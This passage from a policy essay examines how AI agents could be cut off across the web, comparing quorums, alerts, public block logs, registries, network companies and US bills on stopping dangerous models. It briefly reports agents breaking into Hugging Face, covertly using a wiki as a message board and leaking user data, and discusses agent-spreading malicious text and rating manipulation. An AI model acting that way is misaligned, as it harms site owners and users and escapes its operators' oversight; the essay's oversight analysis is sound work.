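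In Zhu and Wang's design, each service refuses new actions under the withdrawn permission and accounts for those it has already accepted. The design doesn't cut off every agent further down the chain, because the hotel agent may also be working for other customers. In their tests, a late action got through when the user's side only cancelled the task or only withdrew the permission, but the services rejected it once they had set up this barrier. The guarantee covers only services that take part, and if a service supplies no evidence, the result is "indeterminate" rather than a success.

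*VERA* (2026) can similarly revoke one link in a chain without cutting off agents that have another valid authorisation, but it leaves open how to spread such revocations at the scale of a working system.

### Sharing alerts but not decisions

An alert exchange passes on warnings but lets each recipient decide what to do. One might have helped in the Hugging Face case. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one service to tell others almost immediately about a security event, such as a revoked credential.

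When each provider decides for itself whether to act on a report, a false report does less damage than a false central block. The agent loses access only at providers that believe the report, and any provider can reverse its own decision. Email receivers already have this choice with blocklists, although many simply follow the list.

Alerts could also centralise control over agents. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which the software that holds an agent's keys subscribes to alerts and destroys the keys when the organisation's login system revokes the agent. This makes sense for a company shutting down its own agent. But if most websites connected their blocking systems to one outside body's alerts in this way, that body could in effect cut off any agent from all those sites.

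A provider can also restrict an agent without blocking it, for example by suspending only its payments. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers how a security event could trigger such a restriction without waiting for revocation.

Companies also need confidence that they can act. According to Reid and colleagues, operators have no forum for coordinating a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it triggered one. With alerts, companies don't need to halt together, but a cautious provider might still wait for others to act first. Someone could also send false alerts about a competitor, so recipients need to know who sent each alert and how often that sender has been right.

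### Requiring several reviewers to agree

With a quorum, the decision is still shared, but it takes effect only if a set number of independent parties agree. Suppose five reviewers examine each suspected agent, and each votes to block 1 per cent of harmless agents and 90 per cent of dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, the shares of harmless and dangerous agents blocked depend on how many votes a block needs.

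| Votes needed | Harmless agents blocked | Dangerous agents blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | about 1 in 20 | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | about 1 in 1,000 | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | about 1 in 20 million | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 59.0% |

In both respects, requiring three of five votes is much better than relying on one reviewer. It also makes the system hard to corrupt, since somebody would need to control three reviewers to force a false block or protect a dangerous agent. If a block needed all five votes, one corrupt reviewer could protect any agent.

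These figures hold only if the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose that in a tenth of cases all five share one judgement, for example because they rely on the same misleading log. Overall, they would then wrongly block about 1 harmless agent in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01), instead of about 1 in 100,000. Detection would fall only slightly, to about 98 per cent.

AI reviewers would be fast, but they may share many more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models, including GPT-4o, on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If AI reviewers' errors about blocking were as correlated as the models' forecasting errors, the quorum would wrongly block about 1 harmless agent in 130, little better than a single reviewer.

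Adding more models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Better models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

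None of these studies tested models on agents' logs, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Giving reviewers different evidence would probably help more than giving them different models. One reviewer could examine the website's records, another the operator's, and a third the payments.

### The cost of a slower decision

A quorum takes time to agree. If it takes four hours and its decision covers nine tenths of targets, the agent in the harm model performs 36,000 harmful actions:

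100 × [240 + 0.1 × (1,440 − 240)] = 36,000

This is twice the figure for the central switch, but it still prevents three quarters of the harm. A fast block covering only a fifth of targets does far worse, leaving about 116,000 harmful actions. The slower decision matters even less when the agent tries up to ten targets for each action. The agent then performs about 102,000 harmful actions, compared with 95,200 under the central switch.

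Providers that decide separately after an alert would get almost the same result if they took four hours on average to act. For instance, half the coverage could come from providers that act within a minute and half from those that take eight hours. A few large, fast providers could therefore supply much of the benefit while smaller ones took time to check.

### Temporary blocks that lapse unless confirmed

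Combining a fast temporary block with a slower quorum removes most of this delay. Suppose any one of the five reviewers can order a block immediately, but the block expires after four hours unless three of them confirm it. If the first reviewer acts after one minute and the quorum confirms in time, the dangerous agent performs about 14,500 harmful actions, fewer than under the central switch.

Letting any reviewer order a block makes false blocks more common, because about 4.9 per cent of honest agents under review would receive at least one mistaken vote. But each false block would usually last only four hours. If an agent takes ten useful actions a minute and a block stops nine-tenths of them, it loses up to 2,160 actions in four hours, compared with 38,880 in three days. The average loss across all honest agents under review is about 106 actions, compared with about 389 when a single reviewer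 wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them for three days.

A four-hour block can still keep a shopping agent out of a sale or a reporter's agent away from breaking news. A hostile reviewer could also order a new block each time the old one lapsed. The rules should therefore forbid a second temporary block based on the same evidence, and take the power to order blocks away from reviewers whose blocks the other reviewers rarely confirm.

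Attackers might try to keep the reviewers offline until a correct block lapses. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) suggests that systems refuse only high-consequence actions when they can't get current information about revocations. Websites could do the same with a blocked agent if the quorum couldn't meet.

### A public log of every block

An append-only log is a public record that people can add entries to but can't secretly remove them from. Each time somebody adds an entry, the software computes a new fingerprint of the whole log. Anyone who has saved an earlier fingerprint can check that the old entries are still there. Website certificates already appear in logs like this, so domain owners can discover certificates they never requested.

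A log of blocks could record the agent's key, the time, the rule it broke and the organisation that ordered the block. Publishing the log need not delay an emergency block. It wouldn't stop a website from obeying a false block, but it would let outsiders find patterns. For example, if ten supposedly independent registries kept removing the same agents in the same order within seconds of each other, they would probably be copying one source.

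Sites could ignore any shared block that isn't in the log, which would make secret blocks much less useful, but they would still need a quick way to look up entries. *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016) makes the more general point that a server can't enforce the revocation of a permission unless it can find out that the revocation exists.

A permanent record can also harm the person it describes. If a reviewer falsely accuses an operator of fraud, the accusation stays in the log even after a correction is added. Entries should therefore leave out users' names and untested claims, and any software that reads the log must check for corrections.

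### Open ratings in practice

ERC-8004 shows how badly a public, decentralised record can work if anyone can write to it. It is a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

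| Finding | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating once those reviewers' ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

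To identify coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and grouped accounts with the same funder. A shared funder is a strong sign of coordination but not proof. The system forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can evade the rule by opening another account.

Manipulation can also ruin an honest agent's score. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000, which the system accepts, would reduce its average to zero. If websites refused agents with low averages, a competitor could get an honest agent blocked for less than a cent.

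ERC-8004's specification includes a warning against averaging all ratings and leaves the filtering to outside services, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems it relies on don't exist yet. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop the attack that uses extreme values. But because most agents have few ratings, one extra rating of 100 would still raise the median agent's score to 90.

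Open entry hasn't spread influence widely either. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which covered more blockchains, found that the Base blockchain had 10.5 per cent of the registered identities but 79.5 per cent of the ratings.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, requiring proof of a transaction, making influential ratings more expensive, and limiting influence per person instead of per account. A per-person limit requires knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Verified identities would show this reliably, but they require a trusted issuer, which agents lack.

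*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the damage from fake identities without identifying anyone. Each participant sets how much it is willing to risk on others, and a payment goes through only along a chain of participants with enough trust left. If honest participants extend a total of $20 of trust to a group of fraudsters, they can have at most $20 at risk with that group, no matter how many fake accounts it creates. This held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. But the system starts from a set of participants that everyone assumes to be honest, and new sellers pay one of them for their first connection, so those participants could become chokepoints.

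### Which threats need a response in minutes

The harm model assumes an agent does harm at a steady rate, but some threats grow. If malicious text spreads between agents and the number infected doubles every ten minutes, one infected agent becomes about 17 after 41 minutes. After four hours, it would become almost 17 million if there were that many agents to infect. A quorum that took four hours would be too slow to contain this, so somebody must be able to order a temporary block within minutes.

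| Threat | Why timing matters | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious text spreading between agents | The number of infected agents can keep doubling | Temporary block within minutes, then a quorum |
| Theft in progress, such as emptying bank accounts | Victims may never recover their losses | Temporary block on payments and logins within minutes, then a quorum |
| A scam that builds trust over days | Most of the loss comes when the victim pays | Immediate alert and a hold on payments, then a decision within hours |
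| Disguised crawling, or ignoring robots.txt | Sites can often protect themselves in the meantime | Quorum decision within days |
| A dispute over an agent's purpose or published content | Waiting usually causes little harm | Full hearing before any shared block |

Even in an emergency, finding out whose agents are involved may take longer than agreeing to block them. In the Hugging Face break-in, a quorum that needed four hours to agree could have acted long before the agents stopped, but neither company knew by then whose agents they were. Exchanging evidence earlier would have helped much more than voting faster.

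Treating urgent threats differently also gives people a reason to exaggerate urgency. A company could describe a competitor's crawler as an attack in progress to get it blocked. When the quorum reviews a temporary block, it should therefore decide both whether there was an emergency and whether the agent did anything wrong.

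## Who should hold the power to cut off agents

Even if a quorum makes the final decision, someone must be able to order the first temporary block. The candidates differ in what they can see, how fast they can act, what they could gain by misusing the power and who can overrule them. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Candidate | What it can see | How fast it can act | What it could gain from misuse | Who can overrule it |
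|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or model developer | Everything its own agents do | Minutes | Hiding its failures, or cutting off customers that compete with it | Regulators and courts, slowly |
| Network company | Requests to the sites it serves | Seconds | Favouring its own products and partners | Each customer, for its own site |
| Industry coalition | What members choose to share | Hours or days, if members must agree | Keeping out newer rivals | Its members and competition authorities |
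| Independent registry | Identities, and the reports it receives | Minutes | Fees and a larger role | Whoever its founding rules name |
| Government agency | What companies must report to it | Hours to weeks | Punishing critics or helping allies | Courts and the legislature |
| Court | The evidence that the parties bring | Days to years | Very little | Higher courts |
| Each website | Its own visitors | Immediately | Turning away rivals' agents | Usually nobody |

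Anyone who detects a problem should contact the agent's operator first, though a criminal operator will ignore the call and even an honest company may react slowly, as OpenAI did in July. Websites do the least damage if they misuse their power, but they can't contain an agent that moves on to other sites. Choosing among the other five is harder, since their decisions can affect thousands of sites at once.

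### Cloudflare's coalition

On 5 November 2026 Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition. Rijo reports that Cloudflare listed 14 problems that agents cause for websites, such as disputed purchases and articles read without anyone seeing an advert, and argued that websites bear nearly all the costs. The coalition is supposed to propose open standards to bodies such as the IETF, so that an agent can prove who it is and whom it works for. Cloudflare also set out a four-level scale for how much a site knows about the user.

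The coalition's announced role is to write standards, not to block agents. But if websites start requiring a certain level of identification, whoever defines the levels will influence which agents get in. Cloudflare has not named the members, so outsiders can't tell whether they include small agent operators or privacy groups, or only large companies that already work with Cloudflare. The IETF's process offers some protection because its drafts are public and anyone can object to them.

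Cloudflare also has more to gain from the power to cut off agents than it did when it only filtered traffic. It launched Kitesurf, a browser built for agents, according to Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week*. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare's new identity service gives users a permanent web address that their agents can show to merchants, although users can stay pseudonymous. A company that sells browsers, identities and wallets for agents could profit by making rival agents a little harder to use. Nothing suggests that Cloudflare has done this, but site owners would have trouble noticing if it did.

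Power over shopping agents is already partly divided. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes an arrangement in which agents register with Visa or Mastercard, and networks such as Cloudflare check their signatures for the shops. Cloudflare therefore doesn't decide alone which agents are approved. But either the card company or the network can keep an agent out. If each wrongly refuses 1 per cent of honest agents, and their errors are independent, about 2 per cent of honest agents will be kept out.

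### Proposals for a public registry

Arbel and colleagues propose a national registry for their A-corps, companies run by AIs but owned by identifiable people. The registry would record each company's owners and public keys, and the state or an authority it designated would vouch for the records. It could also record what each agent may do, such as spend up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. A shop could check a signature and the agent's permissions in a fraction of a second, and a purchase above the limit would fail.

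They argue that the registry must eventually be compulsory, because market pressure fails in four situations:

- Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never chose to deal with the agent.
- A deceptive agent can present false credentials.
- Sometimes both sides want secrecy, as in money laundering.
- Many businesses would prefer not to check, because checking costs money and ignorance protects them from blame.

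Under a proposal by Arbel and colleagues, agents that take economically significant actions would have to register, and businesses would have to check their registration. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. The business would normally learn only that the registration was valid, much as it learns that a credit card is valid without investigating the cardholder. Arbel and colleagues also suggest a lighter version limited to areas such as finance and health care.

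The registry is meant to establish who is responsible for an agent, but it would also be a very powerful off switch. A mail server can ignore a Spamhaus listing, but under this proposal a shop that accepted an agent with a suspended registration could be liable for what the agent did, so few shops would accept one. The detailed permissions could make a suspension less drastic, since the registry could reduce an agent's spending limit to zero and leave its other permissions in place.

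In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) also propose registering agents, and want the registry to be independent. They argue that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to send it. Courts answer such questions slowly and after the fact. In their design, software would check each action against legal terms attached to the agent, including the laws and court decisions in force at that moment. A court ruling could then affect an agent's next action, and revoking an agent's legal authority would work as a "legal kill switch".

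This would put courts in a stronger position than they had against Spamhaus, whose listings took effect within minutes while e360's lawsuit lasted five years. But software would have to interpret each ruling correctly, and a mistake could affect every agent the ruling covered. Blycha and colleagues list the registry's governance as an open question, so the proposal doesn't settle who should control the switch.

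### What Congress is considering for AI models

Two proposed US laws address who may stop a dangerous AI model. Both deal with the same conflict between speed and fairness, though neither is about agents. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October.

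| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the block? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| How great must the danger be? | Imminent, with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Imminent, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| What comes first? | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | The court's decision |
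| How does a court treat the government's view? | It overturns a final order only on limited grounds, such as arbitrariness | It decides every question "without deference" |
| Who checks the models? | Evaluators licensed by the government | Evaluators that register but certify themselves |

Anthropic's draft also requires the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court must consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. A critic objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies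 we believe Congress should act on", according to *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026).

Anthropic later said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws because the wording was "not precise enough", but it doesn't appear to have published a new version. The FRONTIER Act is still in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*), and no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

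A single agent would rarely cause enough harm to meet thresholds this high. An agent that stole $20,000 from each of 10,000 people would cause $200 million in losses, a fifth of the amount required. A lower threshold for agents seems reasonable, because blocking one agent affects far fewer people than blocking a model that thousands of agents run on.

The FRONTIER Act could still affect agents. The bill text from Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), allows an order to be limited to particular uses of a model or ways of reaching it, so the Secretary could stop a model from acting as an agent but let people keep chatting with it. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly works with the developer to evade it, but probably not an unconnected person running a copy downloaded earlier.

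The bill has detailed safeguards. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. A final order needs a written finding, lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must hand over the evidence and justify the order.

But the hearing officer can be someone the Secretary chose, and with one exception, no court may review a provisional order until there is a final order. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never review it. For a blocked agent, 45 days would be even worse than the 30 days that credit reporting companies have to investigate a dispute.

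### Why one body may need emergency powers

Some harm spreads before a committee can meet, and each affected website may see only part of it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI has since admitted that they also turned a German wiki into a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare. The wiki's owners and the Australian government had no obvious reason to share what they had seen with each other.

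Reid and colleagues argue that a company can control its own agents, and a group of companies can agree on shared rules, but no central authority governs agents on the open internet. Failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation can stop. On this argument, a body that receives reports from everyone could recognise a pattern early and act before each victim had investigated its own part.

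This is a good argument for collecting reports centrally, but it doesn't follow that the same body should be able to block agents. In the Hugging Face case, even OpenAI, which had by far the best view of its agents, failed to recognise what it was seeing.

Emergency power is still useful when the operator is hostile or can't be found. If hundreds of sites must each read a warning and decide what to do, many will act too late or not at all. A public body also answers to courts and a legislature, which a network company's security team doesn't. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models, and would require those companies to build the technical means to do so.

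### What happened when the US government cut off two models

The main fears about a power to cut off agents are that officials will use it for political ends or rely on a law meant for something else. Both fears gained some support in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national used its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law, which regulates transfers of sensitive technology.

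The order of 12 June covered foreign nationals inside the United States and even Anthropic's own employees. In a statement quoted in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers, including those the order did not cover, to be sure of complying. Fable 5 was working again by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried to use it to investigate the break-in.

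The government gave no public explanation, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. Two policy analysts quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* warned that unexplained orders would make companies delay new models. The government may have had good security reasons, but without an explanation nobody outside government could judge whether the danger justified the order.

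The order also followed an earlier dispute in which, according to EFF, the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted demands to use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans. A court temporarily blocked that sanction. Courts can therefore restrain an agency, but the June order shut off the models before any court could rule on it.

Defenders of a central power can reply that the government acted this way because no suitable law existed. Refusing to pass one would leave officials free to use older laws with fewer safeguards. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would help, but an official could still cite another ground, such as export control.

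An agency can also be too weak to use its power well. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises this concern in its title. An office with few technical staff would have to rely on evidence from the companies it supervised, so it might block too few agents when those companies objected or too many when a rival complained.

Private control carries these dangers too. A coalition can exclude competitors, and a network company can give in to political pressure without anyone learning about it. When a government agency orders a block, a court can at least examine the order. But a site owner can leave a network provider it distrusts, while nobody can opt out of a government order.

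### Dividing the work

Cutting off an agent involves detecting the problem, deciding what to block, enforcing the decision and reviewing it. In the Perplexity case, Cloudflare did all four. English copyright law divides these jobs better. Film studios detect infringement, a judge decides what to block and can review the order, and internet providers enforce it.

Even there, the division was incomplete, because the Newzbin2 order let the studios add new addresses to the block without going back to the judge. Similar shortcuts are likely if the work is divided for agents, because going back to the decision-maker each time is slow. A rule could allow new keys for the same agent to be blocked without a new decision, but require a new decision to block a different operator.

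Suppose an agent starts emptying bank accounts at three in the morning. A divided system could respond like this:

1. Two banks and a shop report the same agent key to a registry. They can block the agent on their own systems but nowhere else.
2. The registry's duty officer checks that the reports come from unrelated companies, then orders a four-hour block on the agent's payments and logins.
3. Network and payment companies carry out the order and keep a record of what they refuse. A site owner can still admit the agent to its own site.
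4. Before the block lapses, a panel decides whether to extend it. Nobody on the panel works for a company that reported the agent or enforced the block. The operator can later appeal to a court.

Handing the case from one organisation to another takes time. In the harm model, each extra minute allows 90 more harmful actions at 90 per cent coverage. If the handovers add five minutes, the agent performs 450 more, about 2 per cent of the 21,600 that a four-hour block would prevent. That delay is acceptable, provided that the duty officer is awake and the connections have been tested.

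Dividing the work protects honest agents only if several organisations must agree before any of them can block an agent. The arrangement with Visa and Mastercard instead requires agreement to admit one. Dividing the work can also leave nobody with a full record of the harm, as e360 found, so the companies that enforce a block should have to report how many requests they refused.

An independent registry is probably the best body to hold the short emergency power, if it doesn't sell agents or network services and a court can overrule it. It could act almost as fast as a network company and would have less to gain from excluding anyone. But no such registry exists, and network companies already block agents across many sites every day. A mandate written only for a future registry would not cover the companies that use this power now.

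### What a written mandate should contain

A mandate sets out what an organization with the power to cut off agents may do with that power. Laws could impose one on a public registry, and websites could write one into their contracts with a network company. Parts of such a mandate already work in other settings, but nobody has tested a complete one.

| Condition | What it might say for agents | Working precedent | What remains untested |
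|---|---|---|---|
| Listed harms | Using stolen credentials or cards, or spreading malicious text to other agents | The IWF's narrow category of child abuse images | Keeping the list short when the system can block any agent |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable suspicion for a few hours, strong evidence for longer | Acquirers need reason to believe that a ground applies before listing a merchant on MATCH | A higher standard as the block gets longer |
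| Time limit | Four hours unless a panel extends it | MATCH entries expire, but only after five years | Shared blocks that lapse within hours |
| Public counts | Blocks by harm, by who asked, and how many were wrong | GIFCT publishes totals by category | Regular counts of mistakes |
| Liability | Payment for careless blocks | Mastercard can penalise acquirers that leave false entries uncorrected | Compensation that matches the operator's loss |

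The list of harms needs the most care, because GIFCT's experience shows how a category can widen without a new law. Adding a harm should require the same public procedure as writing the original list.

The harm model, in which the dangerous agent performs ten times as many actions a minute as the honest one, gives a rough guide to the standard of proof. Suppose that one harmful action does *w* times as much damage as a useful action does good. If *p* is the probability that the suspected agent is dangerous, blocking it is worthwhile when

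p > 1 / (1 + 10w)

If *w* is 1, the probability must be above about 9 per cent. That threshold falls to 1 per cent if each harmful action does ten times as much damage, and rises to 50 per cent if it does a tenth as much. In the earlier example, 91 per cent of blocked agents were harmless, so an alert alone would justify blocking an agent suspected of theft but not one suspected of being a nuisance.

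A month-long block should need more proof than a four-hour one, even though the length of the block cancels out of this formula. It cancels out only if each lost hour does the same harm, and a small company can usually survive four hours without its agent, while a month might bankrupt it. The blocker will also have had time to collect better evidence by then, so it has no excuse for still relying on suspicion.

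The FRONTIER Act would require a report to Congress every six months on each order and the outcome of each hearing or court case. Public counts of blocks on agents should include those that lapsed without a review. Otherwise, a holder of the power to block agents could keep its reported error rate low by letting mistaken blocks expire before anyone examined them.

Liability is the hardest condition to get right. A blocker that must pay for every mistake will hesitate in a real emergency, but one that pays only for failing to stop a dangerous agent will block too many harmless ones. The FRONTIER Act protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for proven wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. That protection might attract evaluators to a risky job, but victims of a careless assessment would have no claim against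 the evaluator.

A mandate for agents could instead make the blocker pay only when it ignored evidence, blocked more than the evidence supported or missed its own deadline. The payment could be a fixed amount for each hour of the wrongful block, set in advance according to the size of the agent's business. An operator would then not have to prove lost profits, which was e360's problem. It would still have to prove carelessness, and would need the blocker's records to do so.
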